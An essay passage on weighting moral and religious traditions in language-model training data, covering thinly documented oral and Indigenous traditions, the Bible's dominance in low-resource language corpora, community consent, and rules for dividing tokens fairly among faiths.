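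The tests would need about 1,600 independent questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% correct. The animal compassion benchmark has 26. Asking every model the same questions would reduce the number needed. Repeating the most important runs with different random seeds would show how much scores vary by chance.

A well-funded academic group could afford this experiment. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 chip-hours for each of their models. Computing needs grow roughly with parameters times tokens, so one of these smaller runs would take about 8,000 chip-hours. Testing five kinds of text at three levels each, plus one run with nothing added, would require 16 runs and nearly 130,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that is about $320,000, not counting post-training, repeated runs and the scholars' time.

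A positive result would be easier to interpret than a negative one. If 20 passes through the canon improved reasoning but 20 passes through the secular books didn't, developers would have good reason to try it in larger models. If neither had any effect, the model might just have been too small. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, early moral reflections improved results on unfamiliar dilemmas by 4 points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger.

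## What about traditions with little text of their own?

Extra weight can only repeat existing text. The experiment proposed above would need a library of 10 million tokens, and many traditions have far less. If a community's members have published a single book of 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens, thirty passes would supply 4 million tokens, one in every 2.5 million of a 10-trillion-token run. Even endless repetition would be worth only about 2.2 million tokens of fresh text, according to Muennighoff and colleagues' fitted formula.

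A very large model might still memorize the book, but its training data would contain each teaching in only one wording, without the sermons, rulings and arguments that help a model apply a teaching to new cases. Repetition also can't help with teachings that nobody has written down.

### Why the text is missing

Some traditions are mainly oral. In Ifá, a system of divination among the Yoruba of West Africa, diviners memorize a large body of verse. When someone brings a problem, the diviner casts palm nuts or a chain to select one of 256 sections, then recites verses from it until the client recognizes one that fits. UNESCO estimates that there are around 800 verses per section, or about 200,000 in all, and diviners keep adding more. Scholars, some of them diviners themselves, have published collections. Training on these would expose a model to verses but to few of the conversations in which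 people work out what they should do in light of a verse.

Other traditions reach us mostly through outsiders. Much of what survives of Nahua (Aztec) moral teaching from before the Spanish conquest comes from missionaries. In the sixteenth century, the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún worked with Nahua scholars to record elders' speeches on how to live, partly so that priests could recognize the old religion and eliminate it. The speeches are in Nahuatl and probably preserve much real teaching, but historians disagree about how much the friars shaped them. Upsampling them would also give more weight to Sahagún's choices about what to record.

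Tibetan Buddhism has plenty of writing, but web crawls miss most of it. Its canon fills more than 300 volumes, and the commentaries span about a thousand years, yet Tibetan isn't among the 50 largest languages in Common Corpus. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of non-English web pages, found text in 1,868 combinations of language and script across 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, but only 203 of those combinations had at least 10,000 documents. It also found that text labeled as a small language often belonged to a larger relative, sometimes more than 90% of it. A developer who upsampled such a language without checking would mostly be repeating mislabeled pages. For Tibetan, a better source would be the libraries that have scanned the books.

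Some communities restrict who may read or hear a text. Many Māori regard whakapapa, the genealogies that connect people to their ancestors and to mountains, rivers, plants and animals, as sacred. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, describes an app from the Māori company Āhau that lets families record this knowledge. The app encrypts the records on the families' own devices or in a store that the kinship group controls, and the company keeps no copy. Web crawlers can't collect these records, as the families intended.

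A single collection can have several of these problems. In 1890 an anthropologist recorded songs and stories of the Passamaquoddy, a tribe of northeastern North America, on wax cylinders that are now in the Library of Congress. The material is oral, an outsider collected it, and the tribe has since attached labels stating its conditions for access and use. Kukutai notes that the labels have no legal force.

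### When the Bible is most of the language

Many small languages have the opposite problem, because outsiders' scripture dominates the little text they have. In 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script combinations in *FineWeb2*, or 70%, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This figure groups the two together and counts documents instead of words, so it doesn't show the Bible's exact share. But three quarters of the combinations had 1,000 documents or fewer, and the Protestant Bible has 1,189 chapters, so a Bible site with one page per chapter would have more pages than the dataset contains for any of those combinations.

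The tools that find the text add to the imbalance. Developers sort web pages by language with a small classifier, which needs labeled examples of each language. *ConLID* (2025) lists the sources of one large set of such examples, and for 1,254 languages the only source is the Bible. A classifier trained only on scripture in a language may well miss a forum post in the same language. The crawl then appears to contain little except scripture, partly because the classifier missed other text.

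Translation systems depend on the Bible too. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system for translating more than 1,600 languages. Bible translations covered about 1,600 of them, while no other collection of human-translated sentences covered more than about 500. The team warns that biblical language is often old and formal, and that a model trained to write it would sound very unnatural. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) covers a language of northeastern India. The first 31,000 or so rows of its data are Bible verses, followed by stories and conversation.

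In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, one more Bible translation can't noticeably change a model's general moral outlook, but it could limit what the model can say in the language of the translation. The model would learn its words for "spirit", "sin" and "law" from a translator who chose them to express Christian ideas, and it might have seen no local writing about how to live. Temperature sampling, which gives small languages more weight, would strengthen this effect. Speakers might not mind. Most Tangkhul people, for example, are Christians today, and for them the Bible is part of their own tradition. But those who keep an older religion would lose out, as would anyone who wants to know what it taught.

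### Why the translations exist

Hutchinson examined 88 language-processing papers that used or discussed the Bible and found that 48% concerned Indigenous languages. Papers that described the Bible mostly mentioned its size, its availability and the many languages it has been translated into, and seldom its religious character. Hutchinson argues that researchers should also consider where a translation came from, what it means to the people who use it, and why someone made it, which was often to win converts.

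The missionary purpose of Bible translation affects which languages have data at all. SIL International, a US-based Bible translation organization, has long supplied linguists with technical infrastructure. Hutchinson cites the linguists Dobrin and Good, who point out that the most endangered languages are the least likely to get SIL's attention. A developer who relies on Bible translations therefore inherits missionaries' priorities about whom to reach.

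A church that owns the text can also control who uses it. Masakhane, a grassroots African research project, trained translation models on a corpus taken from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, mostly from the magazines *Awake!* and *Watchtower*. In 2023 it received legal advice that this breached copyright. It asked the US-based church for permission, but the church refused, so African researchers lost a main source of text in African languages.

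Hutchinson notes that someone who judges by consequences might ask what a missionary organization does with the money when a developer buys its translations, while someone who judges by duties might ask whether the right people made the translation and whether they consented to its reuse. The Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua argues that the meeting of missionary religions with Indigenous cultures amounts to cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this claim is valid in some cases and perhaps too strong in others. Some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted the missions' Christianity in their own way. A rule against training on missionary translations would therefore also exclude texts that some communities value.

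### Testing for religious bias

Meta's 2023 speech project, described in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, is the largest early example of this reliance on scripture. Its researchers matched recorded readings of the New Testament with the printed text, which gave them 44,700 hours of labeled speech in 1,107 languages. Earlier speech technology had covered about 100 languages. The researchers also tested for bias.

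The team compared speech recognizers trained on these New Testament readings with others trained on FLEURS, recordings of people reading Wikipedia articles. Both transcribed the same FLEURS recordings. Since the team couldn't find speakers of most of the languages, it listed suspect words automatically, taking every word at least twice as common in the New Testament data as on the web. Across 51 languages, these words' share of the output was on average 0.7 percentage points higher for the recognizers trained on scripture.

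The team calls this a slight bias, which is fair for transcription. Most of the suspect words weren't religious (the English list included "you" and "they"). In Persian, where the gap was among the largest, the recognizer wrongly produced the words for "Jesus" and "spirit" only four times in the whole test set. But the test required web text and Wikipedia recordings in each language, so it left out languages in which the Bible is nearly the only text available. No one has run a comparable test on a chatbot, which has much more freedom in what it writes.

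The researchers also consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians wouldn't consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. They noted that this isn't true of every scripture, since the Quran was originally not supposed to be translated. The consultation didn't address whether speakers of the languages would object to their language being used this way. Scripture remains a standard source. For example, *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) uses recordings of the whole Bible to build synthetic voices for small languages.

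### Who may consent

The best-known rules on this question are the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). An international network of Indigenous researchers published them as a counterweight to the open-data movement's principles, which aim to make data easy to find and reuse. Under the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019), Indigenous peoples have a right to free, prior and informed consent, as groups and as individuals, before anyone collects or uses their data. Indigenous data includes data that governments and institutions have collected about them. An anthropologist's field notes would presumably count, even if the anthropologist owns the copyright.

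The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) adds that CARE is a minimum, that a community's own rules take priority over it, and that it covers data collected in the past. A strict reading would require developers to go back through existing web crawls and ask permission for a large amount of material. None of the large developers' published recipes described so far includes this step.

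Te Hiku Media, a charity that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of a community controlling its own language data. It has digitized more than 30 years of broadcasts, about 1,000 hours of Māori speech. *Reclaiming the future* (The Spinoff, 2025) reports that everyone whose material went into its models gave full consent and keeps ownership, and that its speech recognizer transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. Outside developers must sign a contract before using its tools. Kukutai reports that the contract forbids surveillance, mining Māori data and using the tools to build collections of Māori text or speech.

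By contrast, OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognizer it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, more than Te Hiku's whole archive. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) quotes Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, who thinks generative AI can help revive Indigenous languages but that the communities the data came from should decide how it is used. Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialize its data. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that the technologist Amber Craig told an Indigenous technology summit in November 2026 that Māori data should stay in Māori hands.

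### When absence is a choice

As these cases show, a tradition can be missing from the training data without being underweighted. If a community has decided that outsiders shouldn't have its teachings, it wants them given zero weight, and a developer who circumvents that decision wrongs the community even if the resulting model describes the tradition accurately.

Developers of general-purpose models also can't meet the conditions that communities attach to their material. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the terms on which Te Hiku could use certain recordings. Nobody could make money from access to them, the material had to be free of restrictions and already broadcast, and any reuse had to be agreed beforehand. A commercial chatbot would break the first condition by charging for subscriptions and the third by answering whatever its users ask. If the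 community later withdrew its consent, the developer couldn't simply delete the recordings' influence from the model's parameters. A community that refuses may have no objection to AI itself, and Te Hiku, for example, builds its own.

The main argument against staying out of the training data is that the model will still answer questions about the tradition, using travel guides, missionary memoirs and old ethnographies, with no accounts from members to set against them. This is a serious harm, but it falls on the community, which is better placed than a developer to weigh it against the risk of exposing sacred knowledge. A developer could reduce the harm by training the model to say that its knowledge of a tradition comes from outsiders and that some of the teaching is private.

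Deciding who speaks for the community is harder. New Zealand has more than 100 iwi (tribes), each with its own dialect and body of knowledge. Elders might refuse to allow training on their community's texts even though some members would like a chatbot that understands them, and a group's leaders could use collective control to keep a former member's critical memoir out of training data. CARE recognizes both collective and individual rights but has no rule for which prevails. Deferring to local rules works only where the community has agreed on them.

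In practice, refusal depends heavily on developers' goodwill. US tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations, but not outside them. New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't recognize collective privacy.

### What could fill the gap

For communities that do want a place in general-purpose models, someone has to produce more text. The table gives estimates of how much several sources could supply, assuming four tokens for every three words and 150 spoken words a minute. The last column is based on 30 passes over the text in a 10-trillion-token training run.

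| Source | Words | Tokens | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One book | 100,000 | 0.13 million | 0.00004% |
| One Bible translation | 780,000 | 1 million | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 hours of speech, transcribed | 9 million | 12 million | 0.004% |
| Twenty writers, 1,000 words each per working day, for five years | 25 million | 33 million | 0.01% |

Paying people to write produces the most text, but suitable writers are hard to find. Alastruey and colleagues obtained new translated text for 108 languages with very little data. They report that the most fluent speakers tend to be older people who also know the national language but not English, while younger people who know English are less fluent. They therefore let translators work from another language, such as Spanish for K'iche' in Guatemala. Translated sentences teach a model the language but not what its speakers believe. For that, members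 would have to write about their own tradition. A developer who pays them also chooses them, and so influences which version of the teaching future models learn. Writing can also distort the teaching. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about Te Hiku, presents Māori self-determination as a way of life instead of a set of rules, but a paid writer with a daily quota will probably reduce it to rules.

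Recorded speech suits oral traditions better, because elders can teach as they normally do. Archives of it already exist, but a text model needs transcripts. If 92% accuracy is measured by word, an automatic transcript of 1,000 hours would contain about 720,000 errors. They would probably cluster in old names and ritual terms, which matter most to the tradition. RNZ's terms included a check on how Te Hiku's tools handled dialect and names no longer in use. Errors could be worse in languages whose only recognizer was trained on the New Testament. Speech technology can also preserve how people talk without preserving what they teach. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) reports that researchers at the university built a synthetic voice in one Māori dialect from about 10 hours of an expert's recordings. Other tribes could adapt the method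 cheaply, but the voice will read out any text, whether or not it comes from the tradition.

Community-run collections like Te Hiku's handle consent best, but their licenses may keep the text out of the models that most people, including most community members, use. One compromise is to leave the text out of training and let a model retrieve it when answering questions, under terms the community can revoke. The success of *FaithfulBench*'s one-page guides suggests that this could work with very little text. But the models in that test had already learned a lot about most of the traditions. A guide to an unfamiliar tradition would have to explain much more, and nobody seems to have tested one.

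Synthetic text is the cheapest remedy and the most dangerous for a thinly documented tradition. The limit on it follows from a basic result in information theory. Let T be the tradition as its members know it, S the sources that a model has read, and X the text that the model generates. If the model learns about T only through S, then

I(T; X) ≤ I(T; S)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However many pages a developer generates, they can't reveal more about the tradition than the sources did. If the sources on Nahua ethics are a friar's compilation and popular histories that dwell on human sacrifice, a million synthetic speeches by Nahua elders will combine the friar with the histories.

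Rewording can still make existing information easier to learn, as the rephrasing experiments showed, so the result depends on whose writing the generator starts from. If members write a few hundred worked cases and check the variations a model produces from them, the new text may be useful, though the generator will still fill gaps with material from the rest of its training data. If it starts from the web, it rewrites outsiders' descriptions as first-person testimony and removes signs of their origin, such as a missionary's name on the title page, that would have warned a reader. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist whom Chandran interviewed, warns that generative systems could teach false Indigenous histories and stories. Once such text is online, the next crawl will collect it, and for a tradition with one published book, a model could generate more text in an afternoon than its members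 have ever written.

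## What would a fair weight be?

Every rule for dividing training text among moral traditions favors somebody. Weighting by number of adherents favors large religions, equal shares favor whoever draws up the list of traditions, and keeping the web's proportions favors people who publish a lot online. This choice matters less than it may seem, because giving a model more text about a view doesn't make it hold that view.

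### A weighted average of what?

In a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he spoke first of the collective moral view of OpenAI's users, then of humanity's, and said that the company should reflect its users for now and humanity eventually. The two averages would differ, if only because an average of users leaves out people without internet access.

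Altman didn't say what the weights should be. A year earlier he had suggested using AI to poll billions of people about their values (Confino, 2024, *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’*). Such a poll could give every person an equal say, but a developer would still have to decide how to weight texts based on the results.

Views can also be averaged only if they are quantities. If half of humanity thinks people should give away 10% of their income and the other half thinks 2%, the average is 6%, a view someone could hold. If half forbids pork and half allows it, the two views have no midpoint. Carlson asked Altman whether he would be comfortable with an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. Altman replied that users should be free to hold that view and that the AI shouldn't call them immoral for it. This is a policy of tolerance, which differs from averaging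 people's views and may conflict with it.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims that the word "average" conflates. A model could present the whole range of reasonable answers, answer from whichever perspective the user chooses, or give each answer as often as a particular population would. Altman's remark is closest to the last. That would be a strange way to give advice. If the model matched the world's population, a Muslim who asked how to divide an inheritance without mentioning Islam would get a Muslim's answer about one time in four. Answering from a chosen perspective seems more useful, and it requires only that the model know each tradition well, large or small.

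### Five possible rules

The simplest rule is to keep each tradition's share of the crawl. Nobody at the company then decides which traditions matter, and the developer seems to favor none of them, because millions of people set the shares by choosing what to write and publish. But the shares also depend on who has free time, an internet connection and a language that crawlers recognize. The rule also gives more weight to groups that publish more, so a group that wanted more influence could have a language model write a million sermons.

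Weighting by number of adherents counts each person once, whether or not they publish anything, but the size of a religion has little to do with what its texts can teach. Newsweek's *Map shows where Muslims may outnumber Christians by 2070* (2026) reports projections of 2.57 billion Muslims and 2.52 billion Christians in 2035. Buddhists are projected to fall from 4.1% of the world's population in 2020 to 2.5% in 2070. In *The Future of World Religions, 2020-2070*, Leppert (2026) attributes most of the projected change to differences in fertility and projects that the Buddhist populations of China, Japan and South Korea will shrink by more than half. Weighting by adherents would therefore reduce the weight of Buddhist writing by about two-fifths by 2070, although its arguments would be as good as they are now.

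Giving each tradition an equal share treats it as a body of thought, regardless of how many adherents it has. Rabbis have argued about property, evidence and obligation for some two thousand years, and the quality of their arguments doesn't depend on the number of Jews. A model also learns most from its first passes through a source, so moving tokens from a large tradition to a small one should usually add more knowledge than it loses. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one tradition.

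A developer could also weight texts by the quality of their moral reasoning. Religious communities do this themselves, studying some scholars' rulings for centuries and forgetting others. But no judge is neutral between traditions. A utilitarian would mark down an argument that rests on revelation, and a Calvinist would mark down one that leaves God out. Existing quality filters can't resolve this disagreement, since several were trained with chatbot conversations as examples of good text.

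The remaining rule is based on what people would accept on reflection. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into AI. One approach Gabriel considers is what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a principle for different reasons. For example, a Catholic may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and a Kantian because people should govern themselves.

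This is the most attractive of the five rules and the hardest to apply. Rawls sought principles for the basic institutions of a society whose members already want to live together on fair terms. Those principles don't determine how many tokens Jainism should get. Somebody must also decide which doctrines are reasonable enough to join the consensus.

Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which Gabriel also discusses, gives more guidance. People behind the veil choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone who might be a Baptist in Texas or a Jain in Gujarat would probably want a model that understood them either way, and would care little about token shares as such. That favors guaranteeing every tradition enough text before dividing up the rest.

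### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea of Nick Bostrom's. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote.

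In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates such as pigs matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would choose the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, to which no delegate strongly objects.

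Small parties have influence in this parliament because the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a party with 60% of the seats then has a reason to accommodate one with 5%. The drawback is that the parliament's preferences can be circular. With three equal parties, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by two to one. Bostrom (2009) called the model a kind of metaphor that wasn't literally correct.

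Seats in this parliament depend on credence, so a theory gains nothing by having more books or followers. But the credences are Kira's own, and an assistant with users worldwide has no comparable person whose credences should count. If the developer used its own credences, the model would represent the company's moral opinions, which Altman says he doesn't want to impose.

### Dividing ten billion tokens

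Suppose a developer sets aside 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token run, for writing from the world's moral traditions. The population shares below are the 2020 estimates in Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025). The other columns give billions of tokens. The "square root" column uses the temperature formula described earlier with T = 2, a compromise between weighting groups by population and weighting them equally. The last column gives Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians a share each.

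| Group | Share of people | By adherents | Square root | Equal shares | Equal shares, Christianity split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 2.88 | 2.32 | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 2.56 | 2.19 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| No religion | 24.2% | 2.42 | 2.12 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Buddhists | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| Other religions | 2.2% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
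| Jews | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.43 | 1.11 |

If tokens are divided among religions by number of adherents, Judaism gets about 20 million, enough for only eight copies of the Talmud. If each religion gets an equal share, Judaism gets about 70 times as much, or about 97 tokens per Jew, compared with 0.6 per Christian. That looks unfair if the tokens represent people, but reasonable if they represent ideas.

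Splitting Christianity doesn't change its total if the developer weights groups by number of adherents. Pew Research Center's *Global Christianity* (2011) estimated that 50% of Christians were Catholic, 37% Protestant, 12% Orthodox and 1% something else. Those proportions are old, but they would divide the 2.88 billion tokens into 1.44 billion for Catholics, 1.07 billion for Protestants, 0.35 billion for Orthodox Christians and 0.03 billion for the rest. If every group gets an equal share instead, the split more than doubles Christianity's total and takes 22% of the tokens from every other group, even though people's beliefs and the available texts are the same.

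An extra 10 billion tokens would also barely change the overall balance. Ten trillion tokens of web pages would already contain about 480 billion tokens of religious text. Suppose again that nine-tenths of it is Christian. Christians are 38% of religious people worldwide, and to match that share without adding anything, the developer would have to discard about 93% of the Christian text. Few people would call that fair, and it would waste much useful writing. Adding text for the other faiths is better, where enough of it exists.

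### Why equal shares reward splitting

Voting theorists call this the problem of clones, meaning candidates so similar that voters rank them next to each other. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding a clone shouldn't change which side wins. Many voting rules fail this test, including the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. If three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by three points to two. But if B2, a near-copy of B, joins the race and everyone ranks it just below B, then B wins by seven points to six.

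Equal shares have the same flaw, and compromise formulas only reduce it. In the square-root column, dividing Christianity into its three main branches would raise its share from 23% to about 33%. To see why, let f(n) be the unscaled weight that a rule gives to a group of n people. Splitting a group makes no difference only if

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

for groups of any size. The only sensible rule of this kind is f(n) = c × n, which is weighting by adherents. A rule that looks only at size can give small groups extra weight or be immune to splitting, but it can't do both.

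A developer could fix Christianity's total weight first and then divide it among the churches, so that the number of churches doesn't affect the total. One of Newberry and Ord's examples suggests this approach. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. If they follow their single favorite theory, egoism wins by 10% to 9%. In the parliament, utilitarianism has 90 seats whether its delegates form one party or ten.

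Somebody still has to decide which top-level groups get equal shares, and that choice can be disputed too. Pew puts Sikhs, Jains, Daoists, Bahá'ís, Zoroastrians and followers of many folk religions into one category, so they would all split one share. It counts Latter-day Saints as Christians but notes that older churches may see them as distinct from the mainstream.

The list of world religions is fairly recent. The religion scholar Tomoko Masuzawa says that before European scholars arrived, the people who practiced what we now call Buddhism and Hinduism didn't see them as clearly bounded traditions (quoted in Fauria, 2026, *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, Associated Press). Giving each "world religion" an equal share of the training data would therefore build in a nineteenth-century European classification.

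A developer could group traditions by how much their advice differs. The seven Protestant traditions compared in *FaithfulBench* usually led to the same practical advice, so for many purposes they are nearly interchangeable. But traditions can give the same advice for different reasons. A Lutheran and a Methodist, for example, may both tell someone to forgive a brother but explain grace differently. Whether they count as one tradition depends on whether the developer cares more about advice or theology.

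### People without a canon

Pew counts nearly a quarter of the world's people as having no religion, and it is hard to say which texts should get their 2.42 billion tokens. The category includes atheists, agnostics and people who describe their religion as "nothing in particular". About 67% of the people in this category live in China. Pew's current method counts people there as religious only if they claim a formal religious identity, which leaves out many who hold religious beliefs or take part in rituals. When Pew adopted this method, its estimate of the world's nonreligious population rose.

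Hume and Mill would represent some nonreligious people, but probably not a retired teacher in Chengdu who burns incense for her grandparents and has never thought of herself as religious. Confucian classics might suit her better, though some Confucians call their tradition a religion. A third option is ordinary secular writing, such as novels and advice columns. Models are already trained on a huge amount of this, so nonreligious people may have many times their share.

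Leaving out religiously unaffiliated people would raise the Christian share from 28.8% to 38% and the Muslim share from 25.6% to 34%. It would also exclude one person in four, which defeats the purpose of counting people. Even among religious people, a census of identities doesn't measure which books they live by, because a Christian who hasn't opened a Bible since childhood adds as much to Christianity's total as a nun does.

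### A training weight is not a degree of belief

Under any of these rules, giving a tradition 5% of the text does not give it 5% of the model's moral judgment. A theory's seats in the parliament reflect how likely we think it is to be true, whereas giving a text more weight in pretraining puts more of the training into predicting its words. A historian who reads thousands of fascist pamphlets becomes very good at predicting what a fascist would write, but usually ends up no more sympathetic to fascism.

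A simplified formula separates the two effects. Suppose a model first guesses what kind of writer would be answering a question and then answers as that writer would:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(writer | question) × p(answer | writer, question)

The sum covers every kind of writer. More Buddhist text improves the second factor for Buddhist writers, so the model gets better at saying what a Buddhist would say. It may also raise the first factor when the question doesn't indicate who is answering. If the Buddhist share of pages about grief rises from 1% to 2%, a model straight out of pretraining may give a Buddhist answer twice as often, but still only about one time in 50.

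Post-training, or a mention of Buddhism in the question, can change the first factor far more. Text can shift values directly, as the synthetic stories about well-behaved AI did. But the Analects contain nothing about AI, so a few dozen passes through them would shift values much less.

If the purpose of including these texts is knowledge, the model needs enough training text from each tradition to explain it and argue within it. A large tradition well past that point loses almost nothing when a small one gets more weight. A fair weighting would therefore make the model similarly competent in every tradition whose members are willing to have their texts included, even if this takes very different numbers of tokens. Developers can decide separately which tradition, if any, shapes the model's default answers, and they can do this more openly in the written principles they use for post-training.

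### The case for giving religion more

Bill Drexel and Tim Hwang think religion deserves more than equal treatment. Drexel argues that religious commitment increases charitable giving and volunteering, and reduces repeat offending and addiction, more than secular programs do. Professional ethicists, by contrast, behave no better than their colleagues, and one study found they were slightly less likely to pay conference registration fees.

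Drexel also thinks particular doctrines could address specific dangers. Training on the idea of original sin might make a model distrust its own apparently good intentions, and the Hindu concept of dharma, or rightful duty, might keep it from seeking power. Drexel complains that developers treat the vast amount of Christian thought in their data as background noise. Drexel also cites Hwang's experiments with scripture in prompts.

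This argument is about commitment, but training gives a model only text. Religious people may volunteer because friends at church asked them to, or because they pray every morning and believe God is watching. A language model trained on Augustine has no congregation. People who were already generous may also be more likely to join one. The evidence about ethicists even counts against Drexel's proposal, since ethicists have read far more moral argument than most people and seem to behave no better. If reading doesn't improve them, more of it may not improve a model.

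Still, the suggestion about original sin is specific enough to test. Researchers could write reflections in the model's voice that apply the doctrine to its situation, and compare them with secular reflections on self-deception. If the religious version worked better, that would be a reason to use it, whatever share of the world's population believes in original sin.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz is concerned more about people in the industry than about scripture. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, she warns that religious language around AI can encourage a tribal mentality that resists reason, and can give leaders more power to inspire obedience. Drexel's closing image of engineers building an angel is an example of such language. People may find it harder to criticize a company's product if they think of it as sacred. A developer can avoid much of this by describing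 religious text as a source of knowledge, in the same terms it would use for case law.

### The developer's thumb on the scale

Developers' filters and tuning already alter the crawl's proportions unintentionally. The objection that any change from those proportions lets a company tilt the model toward views it prefers therefore doesn't justify existing practice.

But deliberate changes carry a risk that accidental ones don't. A company that raises Buddhism's weight this year can lower it next year because a government asks, and users may never know. Fortune reports that Altman told people to hold him accountable for ChatGPT's moral rules. But most companies don't publish their mixture weights, so people can't hold them accountable for those.

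Consultation helps only a little. Around 15 religious thinkers met with Anthropic in late March 2026, and an April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who attended in March, told Scientific American that the company seemed sincere but that participants weren't sure what would happen to their advice. Véliz suggests judging such companies by their actions rather than their intentions, and keeping their business incentives in mind.

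To set training weights fairly, a company would announce its rule before training, publish each tradition's resulting share of the training data, and let members of each tradition test the model. A fixed rule, even a crude one like a minimum amount of text for each tradition, gives the company less room to favor its own views than case-by-case judgment does. The rule should also give zero weight to material that a community has chosen to withhold.

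### Slavery and violence in the canons

Old texts also contain much that almost everyone now rejects. Leviticus allows Israelites to buy slaves from neighboring peoples and leave them to their children. Aristotle argues in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu code, sets harsher punishments for lower castes. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. If a developer repeats these works 20 times in the training data, the model also trains on these passages 20 times.

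Deleting the passages would remove knowledge from a model without making its behavior much kinder. Slaveholders and abolitionists in the United States both quoted the Bible. A model trained without those verses couldn't explain their argument, and might make something up if a user asked about it. The developer would also be editing scripture, and few believers would grant it that role.

Commentary is a better remedy. In 1845 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, distinguished sharply between the Christianity of slaveholders and the Christianity of Christ. A model trained on Douglass alongside Leviticus learns how people within a tradition have argued against its worst uses. Court opinions also need labels giving their date and current status, because a reader can't learn from the text of *Dred Scott* that constitutional amendments later overturned it. Adding these labels would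 take little effort.

However, commentary doesn't always soften a text. Some living authorities make careful, learned arguments for severe punishments for apostasy or against same-sex relationships. A developer who includes only the commentary it finds agreeable is weighting texts by its own standard of quality, and should say so. If the aim is to represent a tradition accurately, the model has to learn these arguments too. Whether it should ever act on them is a matter for post-training and law, not for the share of tokens these texts receive in pretraining.

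### What text leaves out

The anthropologist Webb Keane doubts that religion can supply AI with moral principles. In Fauria's report, he says that people usually think of a religion as a rule book, an idea that comes from scriptural religions, mainly the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). Scholars have long argued against separating a religion's rules from the messy ways its followers live. A company that tries to extract moral principles from religions may favor traditions with a rule book and distort those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

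Keane's criticism applies most directly to companies that ask faith leaders ethical questions and reduce the answers to a list. It applies less to pretraining on whole texts, which can include a widow's letters to her priest or a pilgrim's diary, where doctrine, ritual and family life appear together. This is a reason to include memoirs and letters along with scripture and theology.

Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that AI tends to throw together all the traditions it has read and make sense of none, whereas living traditions learn from one another gradually. Anthropic says it doesn't want to align its models with any single tradition and is looking for accumulated thinking about how good character forms. That may be a sensible goal for an assistant's character, but it is a poor one for representing traditions, because blending them removes their distinctive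 features first. Labeling texts by school and testing the model on cases where the schools disagree would help keep the traditions separate.

Neither step helps when a tradition teaches mostly through practice. A Shinto priest may teach through festivals and purification rites, with very little argument. Even if Shinto received as many tokens as Islam, a much smaller part of it would reach the model.
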